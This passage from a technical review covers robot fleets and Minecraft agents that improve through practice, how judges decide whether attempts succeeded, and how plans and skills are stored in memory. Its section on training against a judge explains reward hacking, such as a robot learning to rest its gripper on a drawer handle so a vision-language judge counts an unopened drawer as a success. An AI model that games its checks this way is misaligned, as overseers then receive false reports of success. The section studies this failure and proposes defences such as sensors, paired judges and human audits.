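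A drawback of continuous updating is that some of the experience comes from outdated versions of the policy. On a task that involved packing a phone into its box, the team tried three intervals for sending the latest policy to the robots. The success rate was 86.7% with an update every 500 training steps, 80.0% with one every 1,500 and 75.0% with one every 100. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance. The team suggests that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version.

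Running many copies also produces duplicate plans. If a memory has a size limit, fifty nearly identical plans for a wooden pickaxe take up space that a rarer plan could use. But a task may need more than one plan, since a plan that works in a forest may fail in a desert. JARVIS-1 can therefore hold several entries for the same task. A reasonable rule is to merge entries only when the task, situation and plan all match, and to count how often each plan has worked, because one that has worked nine times should be trusted more than one that has worked once.

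In the fleet study, the system keeps recent successful attempts and varies how often it trains on each one. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the failure and finds the most similar stretches of successful attempts, typically ten. It then trains on those stretches more often. One robot's failure can therefore lead the system to train more on part of another robot's successful attempt.

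Entries can also conflict. One copy may have found iron in a cave where another died, and deleting either record would lose information. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared such records in *The View from Nowhere* for agents that write software, which are not embodied but face a similar problem. The team evolved a population of variants that shared the same underlying models but had different harnesses (the instructions, tools and code around a model). In one run of an earlier method, the variants together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than the best single variant.

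Some of that gap is probably luck. If each of 17 variants solved a task 30% of the time, at least one would almost certainly solve it, even if none was better than the rest. But comparing the records did help. On one task, 6 of 17 records contained a working solution and 10 contained no solution. The comparison showed that allowing more retries hadn't reliably fixed the missing solutions, and that the harness could finish without checking whether the agent had written anything, so adding that check addressed the cause. Across runs, using records from the whole population narrowed the gap between the population and its best member by 30% on one set of tasks and nearly closed it on another.

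The biggest danger of a shared memory is that one copy's mistake can spread to the others. If a copy happens to find iron in a village chest and stores "search a village for iron" as a successful plan, every copy may be looking for villages by the next round. A failed attempt that the judge wrongly accepts can spread in the same way. JARVIS-1 stores a plan after it has worked once, so its memory can include plans that worked only by luck.

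A more cautious system could treat new entries as provisional until other copies had reproduced them in other worlds. A plan that works only 10% of the time has a 1% chance of passing two further tests, but a useful plan that works half the time has only a 25% chance, so strict checks also reject good entries. Recording which copy added each entry makes bad entries easier to remove later, and running a few copies without the shared memory would help to detect when the memory is doing harm.

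Ordinary software faults can also corrupt a robot fleet's data. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, the new program may receive an action that the policy computed for the old program's last camera image. The robot would then act on an outdated view, and the log would pair the action with the wrong image without raising an error. In the 96-robot system, every message identifies the program that sent it, and the new program discards replies meant for the old one. The robots also send only complete attempts that a person has labelled as a success or failure.

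### Robot fleets from AutoRT to ENPIRE

AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system, is an early example of a fleet with self-generated tasks. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, ran it in four office buildings, with over 20 of its 53 robots working at once at the busiest times. A robot drove to a spot near some objects, a vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed things to do. Another prompt rejected unsuitable tasks and matched the others to one of three ways of carrying them out:

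| Method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person controlling the robot remotely | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% |

About 95% of AutoRT's attempts came from a fixed program for picking things up. RT-2 contributed only about 44 successes, and the team ran it less often because it did badly in unfamiliar surroundings. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Ahn and colleagues judged the project mainly by the diversity of its data, which included over 6,650 different instructions. They also tested whether the data improved a policy, but describe that test as preliminary. AutoRT showed that a fleet could find its own tasks in ordinary buildings, but it is weak evidence that the robots improved through practice.

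Fleets in 2026 have produced much stronger results, though on tasks that people assigned. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked groceries, three made tea, three made fruit juice, three mixed cocktails and three packed shoes. Each robot uploaded its attempts as they ended, and a central computer continuously updated the policy and sent out new versions. People could step in and correct a robot, and their corrections became part of the data. In four hours, the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of experience.

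A policy trained only on demonstrations averaged 0.76 across the eight tasks. Training on older data that included failures raised the average to 0.88 before the fleet started, and four hours of fleet practice then raised it to 0.95. On the four long tasks alone, practice added more, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.91. Those tasks give credit for each completed step, with half credit for an imperfect one, so 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the drinks and shoeboxes came out right.

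In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the team first trained a policy for each of five tasks using demonstrations and corrections, which brought average success to 81.0%. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, and average success rose to 97.3%. The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not contributed data. The largest fleet, 96 robots, practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and success on that task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

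*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) pools code and training recipes across eight robot stations, each with two arms and its own coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. A person specifies the task, and the agents decide how to train for it. They read research papers, change the training code, test the result on their robots and study the logs. They share code through Git, a tool for tracking and combining versions of a program, and an agent can copy a training recipe that worked for another. Because each agent tests its own idea, this setup addresses the tendency of identical copies to repeat each other.

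In the Push-T task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to a perfect score from about five hours to two. For inserting pins into 4 mm holes, the time to near-perfect success fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. However, each robot spent a smaller share of its time running experiments, partly because the agents spent longer reading one another's work. The tokens needed to reach a successful policy also grew faster than the number of robots.

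Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within eight retries. By the formula above, a policy that succeeded on 44% of independent tries would complete the task within eight tries 99% of the time. The robot's retries aren't independent, since it can respond to what went wrong, and the team counts that recovery as part of the skill. But the 99% figure is a poor measure of how often the first try works.

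### Resets, breakdowns and human help

A simulated copy can restart by reloading its world. Its tools don't wear out between runs, and nobody has to retrieve it after an accident. Robots have none of these advantages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists workspace equipment, reliable resets, success detection and stable conditions as major costs of unattended practice. It also warns that with unreliable equipment, a larger fleet may merely collect more repetitive, mislabelled or dangerous data.

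Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, ran into these difficulties when they tried to have robots practise household tasks. Their initial idea was laundry folding, which they narrowed to folding one sock. After 250 demonstrations, the robot succeeded only about 30% of the time, and a trained success detector was wrong in 10–20% of cases.

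They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect. About once every 100 attempts, though, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it that the robot could pull. Then the robot's success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day, although its policy hadn't changed. The rate recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. The team suspects that constant handling had bent the mitt out of shape. They eventually restricted their main experiments to rigid objects.

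Problems that occur once in a hundred attempts become frequent in a large fleet. The 96-robot fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute. If 1% of those attempts had left an object out of reach, someone would have had to rescue a robot about every four minutes.

The fleet's breakdowns were less of a problem. In a working day of just under seven hours, excluding lunch, some part of the fleet broke down about every 22 minutes, with causes including lost network connections, full memory and faulty joints. The system restarted the affected robots individually while the others carried on, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, the robots would have collected about a quarter fewer attempts. Still, on average only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out a task at any moment outside the lunch break, and resets interrupted them far more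 often than faults did.

People did those resets and labelled that day's 9,834 attempts. Larger fleets don't need more expert demonstrations, as the study claims, but they do need more people to tidy up and record results. ENPIRE avoids much of this work by having coding agents build automatic resets and success checks first, with human feedback. For some tasks, the reset puts the robot just before the hardest step, such as inserting the pin, so it doesn't spend time on the easy part. FIND also avoids most resets by using reversible pairs of tasks. Both solutions limit which tasks a fleet can practise.

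### Practice compared with more demonstrations

Since unattended practice requires so much human work, a team might do better to spend that effort on demonstrations. Mirchandani and colleagues tested this on two real and five simulated tasks, with over 100 hours of autonomous collection and more than 10,000 real-world test attempts. They trained a policy on a few demonstrations, let it practise, added its successful attempts to the demonstrations and trained again.

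Practice typically improved success by around 10%. More practice data soon stopped helping, and on some tasks it made the policy slightly worse. The gains from repeated rounds of practice also usually levelled off. Adding a modest number of demonstrations repeatedly helped more than adding even ten times as much autonomous data. For hanging a roll of tape, for example, increasing the demonstrations from 20 to 50 helped more than the largest set of autonomous successes, which contained 320.

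A likely reason is that a policy's successes come mostly from situations it can already handle. Human demonstrations starting from positions where the robot had failed helped more than the same number starting from random positions. But when the robot collected more of its own successes near those failure positions, they helped no more than successes collected at random.

The team acknowledges that the study has important limits. It trained each policy from scratch on a single task, whereas the robots of 2026 start from large models that have already learned from many tasks. *SOP* (2026) partly addresses this by using such a model. On grocery restocking, adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. But people corrected the robots during that practice, and the experiments used up to four robots, so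 three hours could mean as many as 12 robot-hours. The result agrees with the earlier finding that human help is most useful where the robot fails, but it doesn't show that robots can do without that help.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* comes closer to a direct reply, because its robots improved without further demonstrations or corrections. But one of its experiments supports the sceptics. The 16 robots started with a 79.2% success rate on the packing task, which fell to 64.2% when they learned from all their successes equally. When failures were used to decide which successes to emphasise, the rate reached 86.7% instead. So adding successful attempts to the training data isn't enough in itself, and how the system chooses among them matters a great deal.

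The policies in that study also started out much better than those of Mirchandani and colleagues, most of which had initial success rates between 20% and 70%. Autonomous practice may work best for refining a skill that a robot already has. None of these studies compares practice with demonstrations for the same amount of human effort, including time spent on resets, labels and supervision.

### More copies or simply more experience

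When a larger fleet does better, the reason may be that many robots learn better together, or just that they collect more data. To separate the two, a study would have to give small and large fleets the same total experience. None of these fleet studies did that. *SOP* and *ENPIRE* measured the time needed to reach a target, from which it is possible to calculate the robot time used:

| Task | Robots | Time to target | Total robot time |
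|---|---|---|---|
| Restocking groceries, *SOP* | 1 | 174 minutes | 174 minutes |
| | 2 | 127 minutes | 253 minutes |
| | 4 | 72 minutes | 287 minutes |
| Push-T, *ENPIRE* | 1 | about 5 hours | about 5 hours |
| | 8 | about 2 hours | about 16 hours |

In both cases, more robots reached the same level of performance sooner but used more robot time in total. *SOP* describes its speedup as nearly linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. A single robot had reached 80.5% success after 180 minutes. Two robots use that much robot time in 90 minutes and four use it in 45, and neither group had reached 80% by then.

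That doesn't prove that one robot learns more from the same experience. With only one robot, the computer that trains the policy also had 174 minutes to work instead of 72, so it could make more use of each attempt. Given equal time, the larger fleets were clearly ahead. After three hours, two robots had reached 88.7% and four 92.5%.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* held the practice time per robot fixed, so 96 robots had six times as much total practice time as 16. Success on the packing task rose from 86.7% to 98.3%, which could be due to the extra data alone. With only eight robots, the policy was worse after practice than before, both on this task and on assembling a stool. The team suggests that eight robots may not have collected enough varied successes. A longer run with the same eight robots could have tested whether the problem was the number of robots or the amount of data.

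A fair test could favour either a large fleet or a single robot that practises for longer. Robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration, so a policy trained on many of them may transfer better to a new one. But a single robot can use each improvement in its later attempts, while a large fleet collects much of its experience before the policy has had time to improve. The test might compare one robot practising for 16 hours, four practising for four hours each and 16 practising for one hour each, with the same number of training updates in all three cases.

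## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

The people who labelled the 96-robot fleet's attempts knew the task in advance and what to look for. But an agent that sets its own tasks can propose one that nobody has written a check for, so its judge has to rely on whatever evidence is available.

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance counts a failure as a success, which puts a bad example into the agent's memory or training data. A false rejection throws away a good example and wastes time on retries.

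### Where a verdict can come from

| Source | Good at detecting | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Objects, positions and inventory | Anything the game doesn't record or reveal |
| Program that reads the screen | Messages and menus | Outcomes that produce no text, or text that appears by accident |
| Language model reading a description | Results of new tasks that have no ready-made check | Whatever the description leaves out |
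| Vision-language model watching video | Visible results of almost any task | Brief events, hidden contact and small gaps |
| Learned progress estimate | Gradual progress on familiar kinds of task | Situations unlike its training data |
| Touch or force sensors | Contact, grip and weight | Which object the robot is touching and whether it is in the right place |
| People | Unusual outcomes and the intent of a vague instruction | Whatever the camera doesn't show; they are also slow and sometimes disagree |

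Game state is usually the most reliable of these, but commercial games rarely expose it. To test agents in these games, the SIMA Team wrote programs that look for text on the screen. An agent could pass such a check by opening the right menu for a moment while clicking around, so *SIMA 2* tightened the rules. For some tasks, the text must now stay on the screen for several seconds, and for others the agent may take only a few more actions after it succeeds.

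### Voyager's self-verification

Voyager's curriculum keeps producing new tasks, so Wang, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge success instead of writing a check for each task. After a program has run, GPT-4 receives the task and most of the state description that the task setter uses. It has to reason about the result, then answer true or false, and then give advice if the task failed.

In the prompt's worked examples, two oak logs and two spruce logs satisfy "mine 3 wood logs", because exceeding the target counts as success. Rotten flesh in the inventory means the agent killed a zombie. For any eating task, a full hunger bar means the agent ate the food.

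The last two rules infer an event from its effects, which can produce both false passes and false failures. The judge receives the final inventory but not the starting one, so rotten flesh from an earlier fight would pass as evidence of a new kill. An agent that was already full could pass an eating task without eating. Zombies sometimes drop nothing when they die, so the judge could also reject a real kill. Wang, Xie and colleagues report a similar false rejection, in which the judge didn't recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Comparing the inventory before and after each attempt would be a simple way to prevent some of these mistakes.

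Without self-verification, Voyager discovered 73% fewer different items, a larger drop than from removing any other kind of feedback. This shows that self-verification matters a great deal, but not which part of it matters, because the reduced version lost both the verdict and the advice. The reduced version also spent four rounds of coding on every task, because it could not tell that an earlier round had succeeded. If it ran for the same 160 rounds as the full system, it could attempt at most 40 tasks. A version that kept the verdict but not the advice would have separated these effects.

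### SIMA 2's rubric

The Gemini model that judges SIMA 2's practice scores each video from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as a success. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, with unnecessary actions lowering the score. The SIMA Team chose the model's prompt by comparing its scores with human judgments on a small set of attempts, where people had picked the better of each pair.

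These preferences can show whether the judge ranks attempts sensibly, but not which score should count as success. People may prefer an attempt that scores 60 to one that scores 40 even if both failed. A better test of the threshold would compare it with the yes-or-no ratings that the team also collected from people.

The score is somewhat ambiguous because it combines completion and directness. An agent that picks berries after wandering for a minute might get the same score as one that walks straight to the bush and picks nothing. The task setter, the agent and the judge are also all Gemini models, so they may make the same mistakes. If Gemini confuses one building in ASKA with another, the agent may walk to the wrong one and the judge may accept it. The scores that the team reports for practice in ASKA also come from this judge.

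### Estimating the steps to go

A yes-or-no verdict at the end of a long attempt gives little information about which actions helped. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) built a judge that estimates how much of the task remains by training PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, on recorded demonstrations. Given an image and a goal, the model learned to predict the demonstrator's next action and the number of time steps left until the demonstrator reached the goal. The second prediction needs no extra labels, because the remaining steps can be counted from each recording.

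Let d(o, g) be the predicted number of steps to go, on average, from observation o to goal g. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this number:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

If the estimate falls from 40 steps to 37, the action earns 3 points. If the robot drops a peg and the estimate jumps from 5 to 30, the action loses 25. The system counts the attempt as a success when the estimate falls below a very small threshold. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this much more reliable than training the model to predict directly whether the task was complete.

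Adding up the rewards over an attempt cancels everything except the first and last estimates:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = d(o_0, g) - d(o_T, g).$$

A robot therefore can't build up a high total by repeatedly moving an object towards the goal and away again, although the gains and losses cancel only approximately because training gives later rewards less weight. But the robot can still earn full credit by reaching a state that merely looks finished.

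During practice, one copy of the model acts and learns while a second, fixed copy judges its attempts. In a test of this method, robot arms pushed coloured blocks around a table. One person looked after three or four robots, putting back fallen blocks and occasionally shuffling the blocks, but didn't label any attempts. After about 20 hours, success at pushing one block to another rose from about 62–63% to 87–88%. The result was nearly the same whether the robots started with 20% or 80% of the available demonstrations, so in this case practice helped far more than extra demonstrations did.

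The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the judge had been trained on. A banana tends to spin when a robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

These are large gains, but it is unclear from the description of the real-robot procedure whether people or the model's own success detector scored the attempts. If the detector did, some of the gain could come from the robots getting better at producing results it counts as successes, rather than at the task. The simulated experiments are stronger evidence on this point, because a simulator tracks where the blocks are. In simulation, 10% more robot time, spent on practice, raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised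 it only to 60%.

The judge also depended heavily on PaLI's training before it was given any robot data. In simulation, a PaLI-based judge trained on 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than a judge that was trained on 80% of them but whose vision and language parts had not been pretrained together.

### How accurate robot judges are

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 22 vision-language models judge robot videos. Each model received an instruction and a video, and scored the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The test had 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person confirmed the correct score for each. The table gives the average distance from that score for some of the models. The last column covers only RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot policies that people had scored.

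| Judge | Average error overall | Average error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.61 | 1.44 |

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward 8B, an openly available model, to judge robots' attempts from video. Its average error of 0.67 could mean that it was one point off on two-thirds of the videos, or four points off on one video in six. The second would be much worse for a robot in training, because a four-point error means scoring a complete failure as a perfect success, or the reverse.

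The RoboArena column is probably the better guide to performance on real failures. Most of the other recordings show successful demonstrations, which the team turned into failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with different instructions. GPT-5 mini helped design those instructions and filter the scores, which may have given it an advantage. It came second overall but fifth on RoboArena. Training on the artificial failures reduced the overall error of the team's smaller judge from 1.45 to 0.85, but its error on RoboArena barely changed (0.80 without them and 0.81 with them).

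The general-purpose models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But newer models weren't always more accurate in the test, as GPT-5.2 had a larger error than GPT-5 (0.89 against 0.81).

Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm using three different judges, and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Judge during training | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
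|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward 8B and the person could be partly luck, but the gap with Gemini on the monkey task is so large that luck is an unlikely explanation. In simulation, more accurate judges also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

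Some of Gemini's mistakes were obvious to people. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped to one side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave only 2 to an attempt in which the drawer opened. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled the box. It had apparently filled in what usually happens next in such videos.

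### Why hard tasks produce false successes

An average error doesn't show what fraction of the accepted attempts are real successes. That depends on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and also on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it would on average accept:

| True successes | Accepted successes | Accepted failures | False share of accepted attempts |
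|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 90 | 81 | 1 | 1% |

In general, if the agent succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a fraction a of successes and a fraction f of failures, the false share is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{ap+f(1-p)}.$$

The judge is equally accurate in every row of the table, but when the agent rarely succeeds, the judge has more failures to mistake for successes. The sock-folding robot had this problem. It succeeded about 30% of the time, and its detector was wrong in 10–20% of cases. If the detector was as likely to misjudge a success as a failure, between a fifth and over a third of the folds it accepted would have been failures.

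This is a serious problem for agents that set themselves hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, its judge would need to accept only about 1% of failures, instead of 10%, to keep failures to a tenth of the attempts it accepts. Tasks that the agent completes about half the time are preferable because they are much safer to learn from and provide a mix of successes and failures.

Retries make it more likely that the judge will accept a failed attempt. If an agent has four chances at an impossible task, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each result, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In those cases, a system that stops at the first acceptance would store a useless plan as a success.

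The judge's mistakes also mislead the task setter. With the error rates above, the measured success rate is

$$m = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

If a judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an impossible task appears to succeed 10% of the time and can look like a hard task worth practising. A team that knows these error rates can estimate the true success rate, p, from the measured rate, m, using p = (m − 0.1)/0.8, but this doesn't show which of the accepted attempts actually succeeded.

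### Training against a judge

In the calculation so far, the judge's mistakes are random. Such mistakes slow learning but don't necessarily misdirect it. In the formula above, m rises whenever p rises, so the agent still gets more reward by getting better at the task.

Mistakes that depend on what the agent does are more dangerous. Suppose a robot opens a drawer on 10% of its genuine attempts, and the judge accepts 18% of those attempts, as the formula predicts. Resting the gripper against the handle never opens the drawer, but it looks enough like success that the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning will therefore teach the robot to do this, and its measured success will rise towards 60% while its true success falls to zero.

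A robot in training can learn behaviour that the judge wrongly scores as a success, which researchers call reward hacking. The robot doesn't need to understand the judge or intend to fool it. If it occasionally stumbles on such behaviour, training reinforces it. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of videos can therefore overstate how well it will work in training, because training steers the robot towards the cases that the judge gets wrong.

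*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the vision-language model kept counting unfinished attempts as successes.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini judged robots in training. In most of the failed runs, the models' scores indicated high success when true success was low. When runs failed with SOLE-R1, a model built specifically to provide rewards from video, the scores more often indicated low success. They were usually correct that the robot hadn't succeeded, but were sometimes too flat or noisy for it to learn from. This kind of failure is safer because a person watching the scores can see that training isn't working.

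The steps-to-go method may have a milder version of this problem. Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that success rates could fall if practice continued after they had peaked, and suggest that the policy was optimising the estimated reward too far. They haven't established the cause, but their judge learned from demonstrations, which contain few of the odd failures a practising robot can have, so its estimates may be poor when those failures occur.

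Agents with fixed weights face some of this pressure too. Voyager rewrites a program until the judge accepts it or four attempts have failed, and its coding prompt mentions that the judge checks the final inventory. Wang, Xie and colleagues don't report any programs that exploited this check, and choosing among four attempts is much weaker pressure than thousands of training updates. But more retries would give a bad program more chances to pass.

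### What can make verdicts more reliable

One way to reduce false successes is to require two judges to agree. If each accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and their mistakes are independent, together they accept 81% of successes and 1% of failures. If 10 of 100 attempts truly succeed, the share of accepted attempts that actually failed drops from 50% with one judge to 10% with two.

Independent judges are hard to get, though. If half of each judge's false acceptances came from a shared cause, such as a camera angle that hides the drawer, the false share would still be about 37%. Two prompts to the same model, or two models watching the same video, are likely to share many mistakes. A video judge and a program that reads the inventory would make a better pair.

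An extra check can also introduce new weaknesses. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, not robots. Rewarding the models for mentioning certain keywords as evidence sometimes gave them a new shortcut, while checking the meaning of the evidence helped. Using larger models reduced reward hacking, as did rewards that took the correct answer into account, but neither eliminated it.

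More camera views help with objects that are out of sight, and *SOLE-R1* lists incomplete views as one of three recurring causes of error. In one simulated test by Ghasemipour and colleagues, two robot arms had to insert a peg into a socket. When the socket began to slip from the gripper, only one of the four cameras showed it, and only barely, but the steps-to-go estimate changed immediately. None of the cameras could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team had to add a small reward based on the simulator's record of success.

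On a real robot, a sensor at the bottom of the socket could do the same job. A position sensor on a drawer would have caught Gemini's mistake, and a force sensor could help tell whether the gripper is still holding the toy monkey above the towel. An attempt that only looks successful is unlikely to pass these checks. But each sensor checks only one narrow condition, and somebody has to install it before the agent invents the task. For open-ended practice, sensors are probably most useful for checking common events, such as whether the robot is holding something, because those checks can support a video judge on many tasks.

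People can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated, and they don't have to watch every attempt. If half of the accepted attempts actually failed, a random sample of 30 of them will contain about 15 failures, compared with about 3 if a tenth failed. A sample that size is enough to identify a bad judge, but too small to measure a good judge's error rate precisely. The team should also sample rejected attempts to find successes the judge missed. It has to repeat the audit as training goes on, because a new policy may fail in new ways that the judge accepts.

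Han and colleagues recommend keeping a final audit outside the learning loop, so that its results never feed back into the updates it assesses. Auditors should also form their own view before they see the judge's. In the *RoboReward* test, the people who confirmed the scores could see GPT-5 mini's explanation of why each score was right, which may have made them more likely to agree.

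## Storing experience while the model stays fixed

Voyager and JARVIS-1 keep their models' weights fixed, so when a judge has accepted an attempt, they store a record of what worked and add it to the prompt when a similar task comes up. A language model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so the same model can write a better plan for making an iron pickaxe if the prompt includes a plan that has already produced one.

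A saved record can help on the next attempt, and people can read it and delete it if it's wrong. This approach also works with models whose weights are private, such as GPT-4. But a prompt has limited room, so the system has to find the few records that matter for the current task. A good record also doesn't help if the rest of the agent can't carry out what it describes.

### JARVIS-1's memory of plans

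Each entry in JARVIS-1's memory has a key, which the system searches, and a value, which is the successful plan it retrieves. The key combines the task with the situation in which the agent made the plan, including the view on the screen. The situation helps the system choose between several plans for the same task. To get a bed, for example, the agent could collect wool from sheep or trade with villagers.

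Suppose the task is to craft an enchanting table, starting with nothing. The recipe requires a book, two diamonds and four blocks of obsidian, and Wang, Cai and colleagues count more than 20 sub-goals along the way. Even if the memory contains no plan for an enchanting table, it may contain useful parts of one. JARVIS-1 looks for them in three steps:

1. The language model reasons backwards from the goal to what it requires, namely a book, diamonds and obsidian. It can do the same for each of those, down to a fixed depth. The results become text queries, such as "obtain diamond with empty inventory".
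2. The system compares each query with the tasks in memory and keeps the entries whose similarity is above a threshold.
3. It ranks the remaining entries by how closely their stored view matches the current one, and takes the best entry for each sub-goal.

Both comparisons use CLIP, a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, as do images with similar content. The table follows the diamond query for an agent in a savanna. The scores are invented, and the text threshold is 0.90.

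| Stored task | Stored view | Text similarity | Visual similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain diamond | Savanna | 0.97 | 0.88 | retrieved |
| Obtain diamond pickaxe | Plains | 0.92 | 0.74 | ranked second |
| Obtain diamond | Snowy forest | 0.97 | 0.61 | ranked third |
| Obtain wool | Savanna | 0.55 | 0.93 | removed by the text threshold |

The wool plan has the most similar view but is useless for finding diamonds, and the text threshold removes it before the views are compared. The language model then receives the top-ranked diamond plan, along with any plans for the book and the obsidian, and writes a plan for the whole task.

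Wang, Cai and colleagues summarise this with a formula from earlier work on retrieving documents for language models:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z\ \text{retrieved}} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Here x is the task and situation, y is a possible new plan and z is a retrieved entry. The first factor is the entry's weight, which measures how well it fits the situation, based on visual similarity. The second is the probability that the language model writes plan y given that entry. Suppose two entries have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model writes a certain plan with probability 0.5 given the first and 0.1 given the second. The plan's overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. JARVIS-1 seems to put the retrieved plans in a prompt and write one new plan rather than calculate this sum, so the formula describes the idea more than the procedure.

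A retrieved plan may not suit the current situation, so JARVIS-1 checks the new plan before acting on it. The language model predicts the inventory after each step and looks for missing requirements. This can prevent serious mistakes, such as digging deep underground without enough wood. If a step fails during play, the model generates an explanation of the error and revises the plan.

### What the memory added

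Wang, Cai and colleagues tested JARVIS-1 at several stages as its memory grew to 425 successful trajectories, and success rose for every item they tracked on the technology tree. JARVIS-1 completed 9.0% of diamond tasks, compared with 2.4% for DEPS, an earlier Minecraft agent that has no such memory. JARVIS-1 usually needed two or three rounds of replanning to get a workable plan, while DEPS needed more than six. The two agents differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

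The comparison of retrieval methods is more informative because only the retrieval method changed. Searching by the task's text worked less well than first reasoning backwards to sub-goals. Adding the current view and status information, such as the inventory, gave the best results.

JARVIS-1 practised on the same tasks it was tested on, though the tests used many different worlds. The results therefore show that a plan from one world can help in another, but they are weaker evidence of how the agent would do on tasks it has never tried. The team found that some experience carried over between tasks. For example, a diamond pickaxe and a diamond axe need almost the same materials, so a plan for one helps with the other.

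ChatGPT did almost as well as the larger GPT-4 as JARVIS-1's planner. The team takes this as a sign that memory can make up for a weaker model, but both models had the memory, and planning may not have been the main difficulty.

The team's diagnosis of the diamond tasks supports this. The bottleneck was often the low-level controller, which could not reliably carry out the plan's short instructions, and a better memory of plans doesn't fix that. If a perfect plan has 20 steps and the controller completes each one 90% of the time with no retries, the whole plan works only 12% of the time. Raising the success rate to 95% per step would triple that to 36%.

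### Voyager's library of programs

Voyager avoids much of this difficulty because its programs use ready-made functions for the basic actions. The team calls the saved programs skills.

GPT-4 writes each skill from a prompt containing the task, the state of the game, the ready-made functions and up to five existing skills. The prompt asks for a generic function that later programs can reuse. Voyager then runs the program, and GPT-4 uses the resulting messages to fix it. In one case, a message from the game showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks. In another, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe". The error message showed that no such item existed, so GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe out of acacia planks.

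Once the judge accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program. The system stores the program as a value, with the description's embedding as its key. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do it. The system combines this suggestion with feedback from the game and retrieves the five skills with the closest descriptions. The suggestion serves much the same purpose as JARVIS-1's backward reasoning. For example, a suggestion for how to "craft a stone shovel" would probably mention mining, which the task itself doesn't.

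New programs can call old ones, so a program for making an iron pickaxe doesn't have to repeat the steps for getting wood. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that this lets abilities build on one another and reduces forgetting, since adding a program doesn't overwrite the others.

In the team's comparison, Voyager discovered 3.3 times as many different items as the other methods and travelled 2.3 times as far. The strongest of the other methods was AutoGPT, a general program for splitting a goal into smaller tasks, which the team adapted to Minecraft. The table shows how many prompting rounds each system needed to make its first tool of each kind, averaged over three runs.

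| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102 (one run of three) |

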